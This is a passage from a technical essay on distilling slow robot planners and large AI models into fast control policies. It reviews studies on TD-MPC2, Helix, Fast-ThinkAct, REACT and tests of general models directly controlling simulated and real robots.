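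In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied expert iteration to a planner called TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 learns its own model of how the robot moves, samples hundreds of short action sequences, and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward after each sequence ends. It normally trains its policy by RL, but Wang and colleagues found that on hard tasks this policy performed far worse than the planner. They instead trained the policy to imitate the planner, then used the improved policy to guide the next round of planning.

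Labels go out of date as the planner improves, and earlier methods reran the planner on at least 99% of the examples used in training. Wang and colleagues reran it on only 0.8% and stored the new labels for reuse, which added 10–20% to the training time. Across seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, their method reached a good score after 90,000 steps of experience, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. On the 28 tasks of DMControl, a standard set of simulated bodies, the policy performed nearly as well as the planner.

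Spieler and Behnke later tested agents trained by this method on 24 tasks. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) used a simpler method on 103 tasks, cloning a finished TD-MPC2 planner from recordings of its runs, without DAgger.

| Training method | Simulated tasks | Planner | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, tested by Spieler and Behnke | DMControl: moving bodies | 711 | 706 |
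| | Meta-World: an arm handling objects | 58% | 83% |
| | HumanoidBench: whole-body tasks | 769 | 428 |
| Cloning, by Goh and colleagues | DMControl | 820 | 623 |
| | Meta-World | 84% | 87% |
| | MyoSuite: bodies driven by muscles | 40% | 35% |
| | ManiSkill2: robot manipulation | 65% | 19% |

Percentages are success rates, and the other numbers are average scores. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so the meaningful comparison is between planner and policy within each row.

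With expert iteration, the policy lost almost nothing on DMControl. It beat the planner on Meta-World, perhaps because errors in the learned model and values led the search to worse actions. Some of that advantage could be chance, since there were only eight tasks and three training runs. On HumanoidBench, the policy kept only 56% of the planner's score. One reaching task with very large scores dominates that average, but the policy still kept only about 65% on the other seven tasks.

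On ManiSkill2, TD-MPC2's own policy, which learned by RL and also ran without planning, succeeded in 48% of attempts, against 19% for the cloned policy. The clone's poor result therefore doesn't show that the task needs a search. Much of the loss seems to come from how Goh and colleagues trained the clone, though the margins of error on this benchmark are very wide.

These results support premise 4 for walking and running in familiar conditions, provided the policy trains alongside its planner. They support it less strongly for whole-body humanoid tasks, and the evidence is mixed for handling objects. All these comparisons took place in simulation.

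A very small search can sometimes recover the loss. Spieler and Behnke's method takes five action sequences from the policy and improves each with one step of gradient ascent through the learned model. It uses 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner. Its average score on HumanoidBench was 874, compared with 428 for the policy alone and 769 for the standard planner. However, on one benchmark task it took about 18 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor, almost as long as the standard planner, because gradients are slow to compute and the planner evaluates its many samples in parallel.

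### Planning only in unfamiliar states

Goh and colleagues kept the planner available and switched to it when the robot's state looked unusual. Many recent robots run a slow model and a fast one side by side, but here only one of them chooses each action. TD-MPC2 compresses the robot's state into a list of numbers $z$. From ordinary runs, the researchers calculated the average $\bar z$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the numbers usually vary together. The test computes

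$$g(z) = (z-\bar z)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\bar z),$$

which grows as the state moves away from the usual range. If it exceeds a threshold, the planner chooses the action, and otherwise the cloned policy does.

With the threshold set so that 90% of ordinary states fell below it, the system scored 785 on DMControl, or 96% of the planner's score. Its average decision took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 27.3. To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers added sensor noise, motor noise, sudden kicks, steady pushes and a change in gravity all at once. The planner's score fell by 25% to 616, and the policy's fell by 35% to 405. The combined system scored 586 and used the planner for 45% of its decisions, up from 18%.

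These results confirm that a policy loses more than a planner in unfamiliar states, but the planner also does worse there, presumably because it too learned its model from ordinary conditions. A planner with accurate equations might keep more of its advantage, as Samuel and Verma's did when their pneumatic arm carried a light, unexpected load.

The test was less useful on ManiSkill2, where the same threshold gave a success rate of 32%. Planning on every second step, whatever the state, gave 60%. The cloned policy evidently made mistakes in states that looked ordinary, so checking for unusual states could not catch them.

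The time saved is also an average. Each call to the planner still takes about 26 milliseconds, so a robot that needs a command every 10 milliseconds would miss its deadline just after a disturbance, when it most needs to react. Goh and colleagues point out that the test triggers planning only after the robot has reached an unusual state. They suggest using the model to predict such states and start planning earlier.

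### New goals and constraints

A planner can handle a new requirement without retraining. To keep the soup on the plate, an engineer could add a limit on the plate's tilt to the constraints $g$, and the next plan would satisfy it. The distilled policy has no input for this limit, so it would need retraining or a filter on its commands.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the goal an input. Byravan and colleagues' policy received the target pose along with the joint readings, so it could aim for many different poses without retraining. But it could accept only the kind of goal the engineers had planned for, so it could not respond to a request to keep weight off the left leg.

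In practice, planners that rely on learning are less flexible than this comparison suggests. Byravan and colleagues moved learned models between tasks, for example from target poses to walking backwards, and found little improvement over learning from scratch. The model could predict what an action would do, but the planner still needed a policy to propose sensible actions, and reusing the old task's policy sometimes made learning slower. TD-MPC2 has a similar limitation because it plans only three steps ahead and relies for everything later on a value function that estimates rewards for the old task.

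The loss of flexibility is therefore greatest when the planner has reliable equations and can look far enough ahead to find a solution by itself. The loss also matters more when retraining the policy is slow. A factory can accept an hour of retraining when a new product arrives, but a household robot can't wait an hour after somebody puts soup on the plate.

### When trial and error beats the planner

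A policy trained by RL can do better than the planner it would otherwise have been trained to imitate, although Premise 4 takes the planner as the standard to match. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a racing drone flying through a series of gates as fast as possible.

They used two planning methods. Trajectory tracking first computed the fastest possible flight, which took hours, and then used MPC to follow it moment by moment. Contouring control followed a simpler path but chose its speed along the path during the flight. The RL policy had no path to follow. At each step its reward was

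$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone came to the gate, and the last is a small penalty for spinning. A crash cost 10 points and finishing earned 10.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
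|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with simple physics | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulator with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Each entry gives the average lap time and success rate. Trajectory tracking was fastest when the physics nearly matched its model. But the fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch.

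Song and colleagues then tested why RL had outperformed MPC. When they gave both the same objective, following the precomputed flight, MPC followed it more closely. They also trained one RL policy to follow the flight and another to make progress through the gates. The first failed in the realistic simulator, while the second passed every gate. RL's advantage therefore came from a better objective, not better optimisation. The gate reward describes the actual task and lets the drone choose a new route after a disturbance, whereas the tracking objective pulls it back towards a flight that may no longer be possible.

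The planners could fly reliably if engineers made them more cautious. Earlier work limited the thrust for trajectory tracking and completed every lap, averaging 6.12 seconds, and a carefully tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds. Either might be good enough for a job where an extra second per lap doesn't matter. In separate races, an RL policy trained for ten minutes on an ordinary workstation beat three professional pilots, including world champions, although it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system and reacted with less delay than they did.

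Distilling the tracking planner would have made it faster to run without correcting its objective. At best, the student would have copied commands that left no thrust in reserve. This limitation comes from how the planner represented the race and doesn't apply to every planner. A sampling-based planner could use the gate reward directly, but it would still have to look far enough ahead and finish its search in time.

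A planning teacher helps most when trial and error rarely succeeds, as in Pinneri and colleagues' tasks with sparse rewards. The planner also has to be better than the current policy. Byravan and colleagues warn that if the planner can't improve on a random policy, imitation may settle on bad behaviour. This is one reason they added RL.

The teacher limits the student's performance when its model is wrong, when its objective represents the task poorly, or when the student has learned nearly all it can from the teacher. AlphaGo Zero's training showed this limit with human teachers. A network trained on human games predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught program was beating it. Expert iteration can raise the limit by improving the search, but on a robot it can't correct errors in the model without new measurements.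 RL with a suitable reward can take the policy past its teacher, as it did for the simulated arm that lifted a can out of a box.

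## Robots that run a slow model and a fast one together

Distillation usually removes the slow model from the robot, but many current robots keep one running alongside a fast network. The slow model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. It updates a goal several times a second in some robots and every few seconds in others. The fast network is much smaller and turns the latest goal and sensor readings into motor commands. If somebody asks the robot to clear the table, the VLM might output "pick up the plate" as the next goal, and the fast network would close the gripper on the plate's rim.

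This design avoids part of the loss in premise 4, because a large model is still available when someone makes a new request. But the fast network must already have learned to carry out any command the slow model sends.

### Inside Helix

*Helix* describes a system that the robot maker Figure announced in 2025 to control the upper body of its humanoids. The slow part, which Figure calls System 2, is an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it compresses a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a written command into a single latent vector (a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words), which it stores in shared memory.

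The fast part, System 1, has 80 million parameters, just over 1% as many as System 2. It runs 200 times a second on a separate processor. Each time, it reads the newest vector and its own camera and joint readings, then outputs 35 numbers that set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It therefore sends 22 to 29 commands for each new vector. If a plate starts to slip, System 1 can respond from its own camera input without waiting for System 2.

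Figure trained both parts together on about 500 hours of teleoperation. The recordings had no written commands, so a VLM watched each clip and supplied an instruction that could have produced the movement. Figure describes the training loss only as standard regression. With squared error, it would be

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| \pi_\theta\big(o_t,\; z_\phi(o_{t-d},\, l)\big) - a_t \right\|^2\right],$$

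where $a_t$ is the operator's action, $l$ is the instruction, $z_\phi$ is the vector from System 2 and $\pi_\theta$ is System 1. Both sets of weights change to reduce the same error, so System 2 learns to produce whatever numbers help System 1 copy the operator.

On the robot, the vector always comes from a slightly older image than the one System 1 is using. Figure measured this delay, $d$, and reproduced it in training. Otherwise System 1 would have learned to rely on fresher vectors than it gets on the robot, which is another form of distribution shift.

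Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data. When told to pick up "the desert item", one robot chose a toy cactus. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that the design can work than of how reliably it works.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends the system to the whole body by adding a third network, System 0, for balance. It has 10 million parameters and sends joint commands 1,000 times a second. This System 0 is a learned policy that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, whereas Qin and colleagues used the name for conventional control mathematics. Figure trained it by RL in more than 200,000 parallel simulations to follow over 1,000 hours of human movement converted to the robot's joints. In a demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions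 without human help.

### Vectors or words

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, a fine-tuned Gemini model instead gave a VLA instructions in words, and a success detector determined when to move on to the next one. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer reasoning model that interprets video, calls other programs as tools and coordinates several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA with whole-body control in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its successor in November, which is meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety.

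The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses smaller models. The planner in its π0.5 is PaliGemma, an open VLM with about 3 billion parameters, and the planner in π0.7, from April 2026, is also comparatively small. A second network then generates the motion as an action chunk.

A vector can carry details that are hard to put into words, such as exactly where on the rim to grasp. However, only a model trained together with the fast network can produce a useful one. An instruction in words is less precise, but people can read it, and engineers can replace the model that writes it without retraining the VLA.

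### Where the fast network gets its skill

The fast networks in these robots learn mostly from human demonstrations. In Helix, the slow model gives System 1 a goal, but people provide the examples of how to move, so Helix does not show a planner or a general AI teaching a fast policy. Its System 0 comes closer to the methods in the argument because it learned by trial and error in simulation, though the movements it was trained to follow came from people.

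People usually collect demonstrations by teleoperation. In one common arrangement, a person moves a "leader" arm by hand and a second arm copies it, while cameras and force sensors record what happens. The recordings pair the robot's own sensor readings with the right movements, which is what the learner needs, but making them takes a lot of labour. Helix's 500 hours would take one operator about three months at 40 hours a week.

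Companies are therefore also collecting data from people who have no robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its robots could navigate cluttered spaces after training only on first-person video of people. *Introducing Index* describes an app that Figure built to collect data on physical activity from the public, after commercial suppliers could not provide enough variety or quality. Such recordings are cheaper, but they don't contain robot motor commands, so Figure still adds demonstrations for particular tasks.

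Figure trained Helix 2.5 on the Index data and tested it in 30 rented homes the robot had never entered, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Adding the Index data raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, with the same network design and demonstrations for each task. This is strong evidence that broad human data help a robot cope with unfamiliar places, though the robot still failed nearly half the time.

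### Training a model to act as if it had reasoned

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. This can help with long tasks, but writing about 250 tokens of reasoning can take several seconds. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to get the benefit of that reasoning without writing it out.

The teacher and the student start as copies of the same VLM with 3 billion parameters. For each situation, the teacher writes five chains of reasoning, each ending in a path for the gripper across the image. A reward scores how well each path matches the task, and RL trains the teacher to produce higher-scoring reasoning more often. The student then trains on the best and worst of the five chains, $y^+$ and $y^-$.

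The student writes nothing. It produces six latent vectors $z$ in place of the text, followed by five points $\hat p_i$ along the gripper's path, which it predicts all at once. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} + \left\| h_{\text{teacher}} - h \right\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left\| \hat p_i - p_i \right\|^2 .$$

The last term compares the predicted points with the correct ones, $p_i$. The middle term makes the student's internal values $h$ match the teacher's at the place where the teacher is about to state its path. The first term deals with the reasoning itself, for which nobody can say what the correct vectors would be. A small language model, the verbalizer, translates the vectors back into text, and training minimises

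$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p(y^+\mid z)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid z)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)\right)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to a piece of reasoning when it has the vectors, and $p_0$ is the probability without them. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is set to 0.1. The loss falls when the vectors make the good reasoning more likely and the bad reasoning less likely. The robot doesn't need the verbalizer after training. A separate action network, which learned from demonstrations, turns the student's planned path into motor commands.

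Huang and colleagues compared the result with ThinkAct, an earlier VLA that reasons in text, on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Model | Time per decision | LIBERO | SimplerEnv-Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 7,513 ms | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 5,674 ms | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 805 ms | 89.7% | 68.7% |

The new model was seven times as fast as a ThinkAct model of the same size and succeeded more often. On simulated two-arm tasks, it succeeded in 65.7% of attempts, compared with 62.4% for ThinkAct and 56.4% for the action network without a reasoning model. When the simulator also varied the surroundings at random, the three rates fell to 26.4%, 24.7% and 22.8%.

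The student scored 52.8 points, above its teacher's 49.8, on questions about planning and about videos of everyday and robot tasks. One likely reason is that it learned from only the teacher's best attempts and was trained to avoid the worst. The teacher scored 46.5 when it answered without reasoning, so reasoning added only about three points on these questions. The result shows that a model can absorb reasoning that helps this modestly, but it is weaker evidence about problems that can't be solved without long reasoning. Even at 805 milliseconds per decision, the robot would get only about 1.2 decisions a second and would still depend on action chunks between them.

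### Fewer refinement steps

Many of the networks that produce action chunks are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several steps. A closely related method, flow matching, works in much the same way. During training, it mixes a demonstrated chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,a + \tau\,\epsilon ,$$

and the network learns which way to change $x_\tau$ to get back to a good chunk. To act, the robot starts from pure noise ($\tau = 1$) and takes small steps towards $\tau = 0$. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so these policies avoid the averaging problem of squared error. The drawback is that every step requires another pass through the network.

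Taking one large step instead doesn't work well. Pure noise doesn't show which movement the network is heading for, so its best single prediction is close to the average of all of them. Every point on a refinement path leads to the same final chunk, so distillation trains the student to give the same answer from a noisier point as from a slightly cleaner one further along. By doing this over the whole path, the student learns to jump from noise to the finished chunk. Consistency Policy brought the idea to robots in 2024.

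Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FA-RDP*, use a version of this loss for tasks in which a robot has to respond to contact forces:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \left\| f_\theta(x_k) - f_{\bar\theta}(x_r) \right\|^2 + \lambda_2 \left\| f_\theta(x_k) - a \right\|^2 .$$

The network $f$ predicts the finished chunk from a noisier point $x_k$ or a cleaner point $x_r$. The weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly updated copy of the student's weights. The second term pulls the prediction towards the human demonstration. It has the same form as the squared error in behaviour cloning, so it may also push the student towards a single way of doing the task.

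Zhuo and colleagues collected 60 teleoperated demonstrations for each of three tasks, in which an arm had to tip a box, flip a switch or press a button. Two blocks stood in front, so the arm could approach in several ways. Each method made 20 attempts per task on the real robot. With one refinement step and no distillation, the fast policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. After distillation it succeeded in 61.7%, compared with 51.7% for the best earlier method, which took several steps. Consistency Policy succeeded in only 1.7%, but the researchers had retrained it for their own setup, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works on the tasks it was designed for.

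The distilled policy lost the variety that makes diffusion useful. In 80 further attempts at each task, it nearly always used the same approach, while the multi-step policies used all four approaches the researchers counted. Zhuo and colleagues therefore kept both versions. Their system chooses between them using a learned estimate of how many good options remain. It runs the slower policy at 10 Hz while the arm is approaching, then switches to the distilled one at 30 Hz once contact has narrowed the choice. The combination succeeded in 81.7% of attempts. The slower policy takes under 50 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for its 10 Hz loop.

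### Acting on old images

A fast network doesn't help much if the robot is carrying out a plan based on an old image. *REACT* (2026) measures how much this worsens the performance of π0.5, which predicts chunks of 50 actions. At 30 actions a second, a chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds.

Predicting a new chunk more often made the robot less successful at ordinary tasks such as stacking bowls and unscrewing bottle caps. Each new prediction could follow a different way of doing the task, so the arm switched between them and kept repeating failed attempts. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that carrying out longer chunks can prevent errors from compounding.

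REACT changes a chunk that is already under way. It divides the 50 actions into five blocks of ten and gives each block a different amount of noise. The next block to be carried out is nearly finished, with $\tau = 1/5$, and the last is pure noise, with $\tau = 1$. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. Take the most recent processed image and refine all five blocks by one step, which lowers each block's $\tau$ by 1/5.
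2. Carry out the first block, which has now reached $\tau = 0$.
3. Move the other four blocks forward one place.
4. Add a new block of pure noise at the end.

Each action is refined five times, with a newer image each time, before the robot carries it out. Because the blocks stay together throughout, the robot is less likely to switch to a different approach halfway. The network has to learn to handle mixed noise levels, so the policy needs retraining. Separate processes encode the camera images so the robot never has to pause for them, but an encoded image is on average 233 milliseconds old when the network uses it.

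The researchers tested this on two kinds of real robot. Besides the ordinary tasks, one robot had to pour rice and stop at the right level, and another had to click a mouse when a screen turned green.

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Pouring rice | Time to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out all 50 actions | 58.7% | 3% | 1,505 ms |
| Predict again after 10 actions | 35.9% | 33% | 768 ms |
| Predict the next chunk while moving | 17.7% | 0% | 747 ms |
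| REACT | 64.8% | 63% | 734 ms |
| Person operating the robot | not tested | not tested | 705 ms |

Most of the improvement in reaction time came from using new images more often. REACT's main advantage is that it used them more often without making the robot worse at the task. The team trained each policy only once, so luck in training may account for some of the smaller differences. Part of the 734 milliseconds is the time the arm takes to move, since a person operating the same robot was hardly faster. Both REACT and the human operator would probably be too slow to respond to a slipping plate, so the robot would need a faster controller underneath.

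### What makes a good pairing

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a VLM breaks a task into short written instructions for a VLA. Most tests used a simulated two-armed robot and older Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers compared a VLA that received the whole request directly, a simple pairing of a VLM and a VLA, and a pairing that combined the best choices from their separate experiments.

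| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple pairing | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best pairing | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

An indirect instruction might ask for "the object you pour coffee in" instead of a mug. On the real robot, the task was to put fruit on plates of the same colour, and the numbers are counts of correctly placed fruit. The best pairing in simulation had an unfair advantage because it used simulator data to identify which objects were touching and to help judge whether a step had succeeded. The version on the real robot used only images and still did best, although the test included only 15 pieces of fruit.

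Letting the VLM reason before giving an instruction improved results throughout, but using a larger VLM did not. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different models, planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded in 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of attempts. The researchers suggest that the tasks needed little knowledge, and that size may matter more when a robot has to use something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine. On tasks like these, a more capable general model alone would not make the robot much better.

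The timing of the switch back to the VLM mattered more. Checking whether the current step had succeeded worked best, even when the check was sometimes wrong. Asking the VLM to predict how long a step would take worked worst, because the VLA's speed varied too much. Calling the VLM every four to eight seconds was a reasonable compromise, but the scenes were static and the researchers left delay out of the study. A plate on a moving conveyor belt could be out of reach before the next call.

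The VLM's memory of the current attempt made little difference, but a summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task helped. Such a summary can show which instructions this particular VLA tends to carry out well.

The system relied heavily on the VLA's ability to follow varied instructions. After Hu and colleagues trained π0.5 further on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, because the VLA responded less well to other instructions. This is a problem for premise 7. Training a VLA quickly for one new job could make it worse at others, unless the engineers keep separate copies or continue to train it on a wide range of instructions.

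## Whether a general AI model can be the teacher

Most of the skill in Helix and π0.5 came from human demonstrations. Premise 5 is that a general AI could be the teacher instead, either by choosing the robot's actions itself or by using tools such as planners and simulators.

Using a general model directly as the teacher assumes that it already knows how to move a robot and is merely too slow. Having the model build the teacher with tools assumes only that it can write a planner, set up a simulator or run RL well enough to get a good teacher, even if it would choose movements poorly itself.

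If the model could choose the right movements for the robot, its slowness would be a minor problem. At one decision every four seconds, labelling 100,000 simulated states would take about 111 hours, and a hundred copies running in parallel would finish in just over an hour. The useful test is therefore how well a model controls a robot when its decisions have no time limit.

### Legged robots with time stopped

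Berman and colleagues ran such a test in *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic's July 2026 study of twelve language models. They connected the models to robots in four ways:

- **Direct commands.** The model chooses every motor command from the latest sensor readings.
- **A written controller.** The model writes a Python function from readings to commands, which then runs without it.
- **A self-trained policy.** The model designs the reward, the network and the training schedule, then trains a policy by RL.
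- **A pretrained policy.** The model instructs or corrects a policy that somebody else trained.

When testing balance, the researchers paused the simulator while the model chose each action. Without extended reasoning, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 calls a second, so producing one second of movement at the 83 Hz that legged robots need takes between three and a half and seven minutes.

Commanding the motors directly still mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on its feet but couldn't make it stand up from a collapsed position. No model got a 29-joint humanoid to stand up even once, whether the model commanded the motors, wrote a controller or trained a policy.

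If the teacher model can't make the robot stand up, even a perfect copy of it would run faster but fail in the same way. But the task is not impossible, since Pinneri and colleagues' sampling planner made a different simulated humanoid stand up without any general knowledge.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) gave a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a related test: guiding a simulated legged body over an obstacle course. Astra specified the body motions, and a pretrained controller drove the joints to follow them. A 30-second run took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, so the physics was paused for about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. Astra became steadier and got further over five successive attempts, but none reached the goal. Nobody appears to have repeated the humanoid stand-up test with the newer models.

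### A fixed arm

Berman and colleagues' arm tests used a simulated seven-joint arm in LIBERO, a benchmark of kitchen-like tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, and returned a small hand movement. The simulator kept running between calls this time, but a fixed arm can stay still until the model replies.

Each model made 200 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% (11 successes). Newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, but an attempt succeeds only if every stage does.

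A small red cross on the image from the gripper's camera improved this a lot. The model could move the cross to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a ten-task subset, this tool raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained similar information but made almost no difference.

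Longer reasoning helped little in most of the tests and sometimes made results worse. The models seem to have lacked accurate object positions more than time to think, which counts against the idea that they were merely slow. But the cursor result also suggests that they had learned more about handling objects than their 5.5% score implied, and could use it once they had the objects' positions.

### What newer models can do with an arm

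Later models have done better than the earlier ones, which had low success rates on simple arm tasks. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six of the later models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 43% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 33%.

The interface was also easier than Anthropic's. The model gave a target position for the hand, and ordinary software moved the hand there in a straight line, using about eleven commands per call. The prompt included general advice, such as lifting an object a few centimetres to check the grasp. But the easier interface can't be the only reason for the result, because Claude Opus 5 never got above 12% with the same setup and GPT-6 Luna never succeeded.

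Reasoning now helps the best models. At higher effort, Astra rose from 28% to 44% and Opus 5.5 from 9% to 33%, although Opus 5 did worse at high effort than at low.

Other comparisons show large differences between models that use the same interface. In *VIA* (2026), where a coding agent controls the robot through a visual interface, success rose from 38% to 73% to 100% with successively stronger OpenAI models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of 2,100 attempts and Astra in 22.48%. The best of 40 specialised robot policies averaged 19.34%, but Astra also received a written description of each task, which those policies did not.

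Better measurements helped these models, as the cursor had helped the earlier ones. In one attempt without measuring tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash identified the right bowl and plate, but then spent six calls moving the gripper back and forth across 14 cm, trying to centre it over the bowl. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools that outline an object, measure its distance, track points on it and suggest grasps. On 60 simulated tasks, Gemini's success rate rose from 16.7% to 71.7% and Astra's from 63.3% to 93.3%. The simulator paused during every call. With the tools, Astra's attempts averaged 7.3 minutes, and 83% of that time was spent waiting for the model to respond.

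The skill also carries over to some physical robots. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes trials that the AI data company Toloka ran on a two-armed Trossen robot. Each of 20 scenes contained three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object into the right container. When Astra chose the movements from camera images, the robot succeeded in 90% of the scenes, after some adjustments for the model's delay. Each attempt cost about $5. When Astra had only a text description of the scene and chose from a menu of ready-made movements, the robot succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test with one object and one container. That agrees with the simulated results, since a text description leaves out much of the geometry.

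Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, had less success with a wider range of real tasks. Astra handled basic picking and placing reliably but completed only 40% of attempts overall. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* ended its hardware trials early, after unsafe commands from Astra damaged equipment.

Precise contact is still a problem. On RoboDojo, Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, while the best specialised policy did so in 59% of attempts. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best policy, and once knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Zhou and colleagues designed tasks that need either exact alignment or turning and moving at the same time, and Astra solved 11.1% of them. In Espinola and colleagues' tests, no model put two mugs on the correct plates in 180 attempts.

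In most of these tests, conventional software also helped the model considerably. The model chose where the hand should go, and a program worked out the joint angles and kept the arm on course. When Astra had to set the joint positions itself in *Embo-Harness* (2026), it succeeded in 20% of attempts, 23 percentage points lower than with the software's help. *Embo-Harness* concludes that Astra's skill doesn't come mainly from having learned how robots move. This matters little for an arm, because the software already exists and a student can learn from the joint movements it produces. Legs and fingers are harder, because a target position doesn't determine how to keep a body upright or roll a pen between two fingers.

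It is therefore now roughly true that a general model's only problem in picking up and placing ordinary objects with a gripper is that it is too slow. A teacher that succeeds in 90% of attempts is worth distilling into a fast controller. On tasks that need balance or precise contact, general models still fail even when they have plenty of time.

### Rare successes as training data

A weak teacher might still be useful if engineers keep only its successful attempts. Berman and colleagues suggest that their models' occasional successes could already serve as robot training data. Attempts are cheap to repeat in simulation. At the highest effort in Espinola and colleagues' tests, Astra cost $709 for 100 attempts, or about $16 per success, so 20 successes would cost about $320. At the 5.5% success rate from July, 20 successes would take about 364 attempts.

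Filtering needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded. A simulator can check this exactly, but on a real robot somebody or something has to judge. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts succeed, and an automatic judge is right about a share $s$ of both the successes and the failures. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-s)} .$$

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, report that the best of thirteen AI judges on one benchmark had an accuracy of 0.77, averaged over successes and failures. With a judge of that accuracy ($s = 0.77$), only 16% of the accepted examples would be real successes if 5.5% of attempts succeed ($p = 0.055$), compared with 72% if 44% succeed ($p = 0.44$). When successes are rare, they are therefore hard to identify as well as slow to produce, and better models help with both problems.

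Filtering also favours easy situations. If the model succeeds only when the plate is near the gripper, the student gets no examples of reaching for one further away. If the model never succeeds, as with the humanoid, filtering leaves no examples to train on.

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) trained a fast policy partly on the successes of a general model, Astra. They used a small physical robot arm and four tasks: operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. Astra first received five human demonstrations of each task in its prompt. It stacked the cups in 8 of 10 attempts but closed the lid in only 2. Adding short examples of how to correct a misaligned gripper raised its successes to 10 for the cups and 5 for the lid.

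The researchers then collected 20 successful runs by Astra for each task. These often took tens of minutes to make, and sometimes more than 100. The time and cost fell sharply after the first one or two successes, possibly because Astra could reuse pieces of earlier runs. These figures exclude failed attempts.

One version of π0.5 was trained on 20 human demonstrations and 20 of Astra's runs per task, and another on 40 human demonstrations. Each succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts. The policy's target rate was 30 commands a second, and it reached about 19 in bench tests, so training turned some very slow behaviour into a fast controller.

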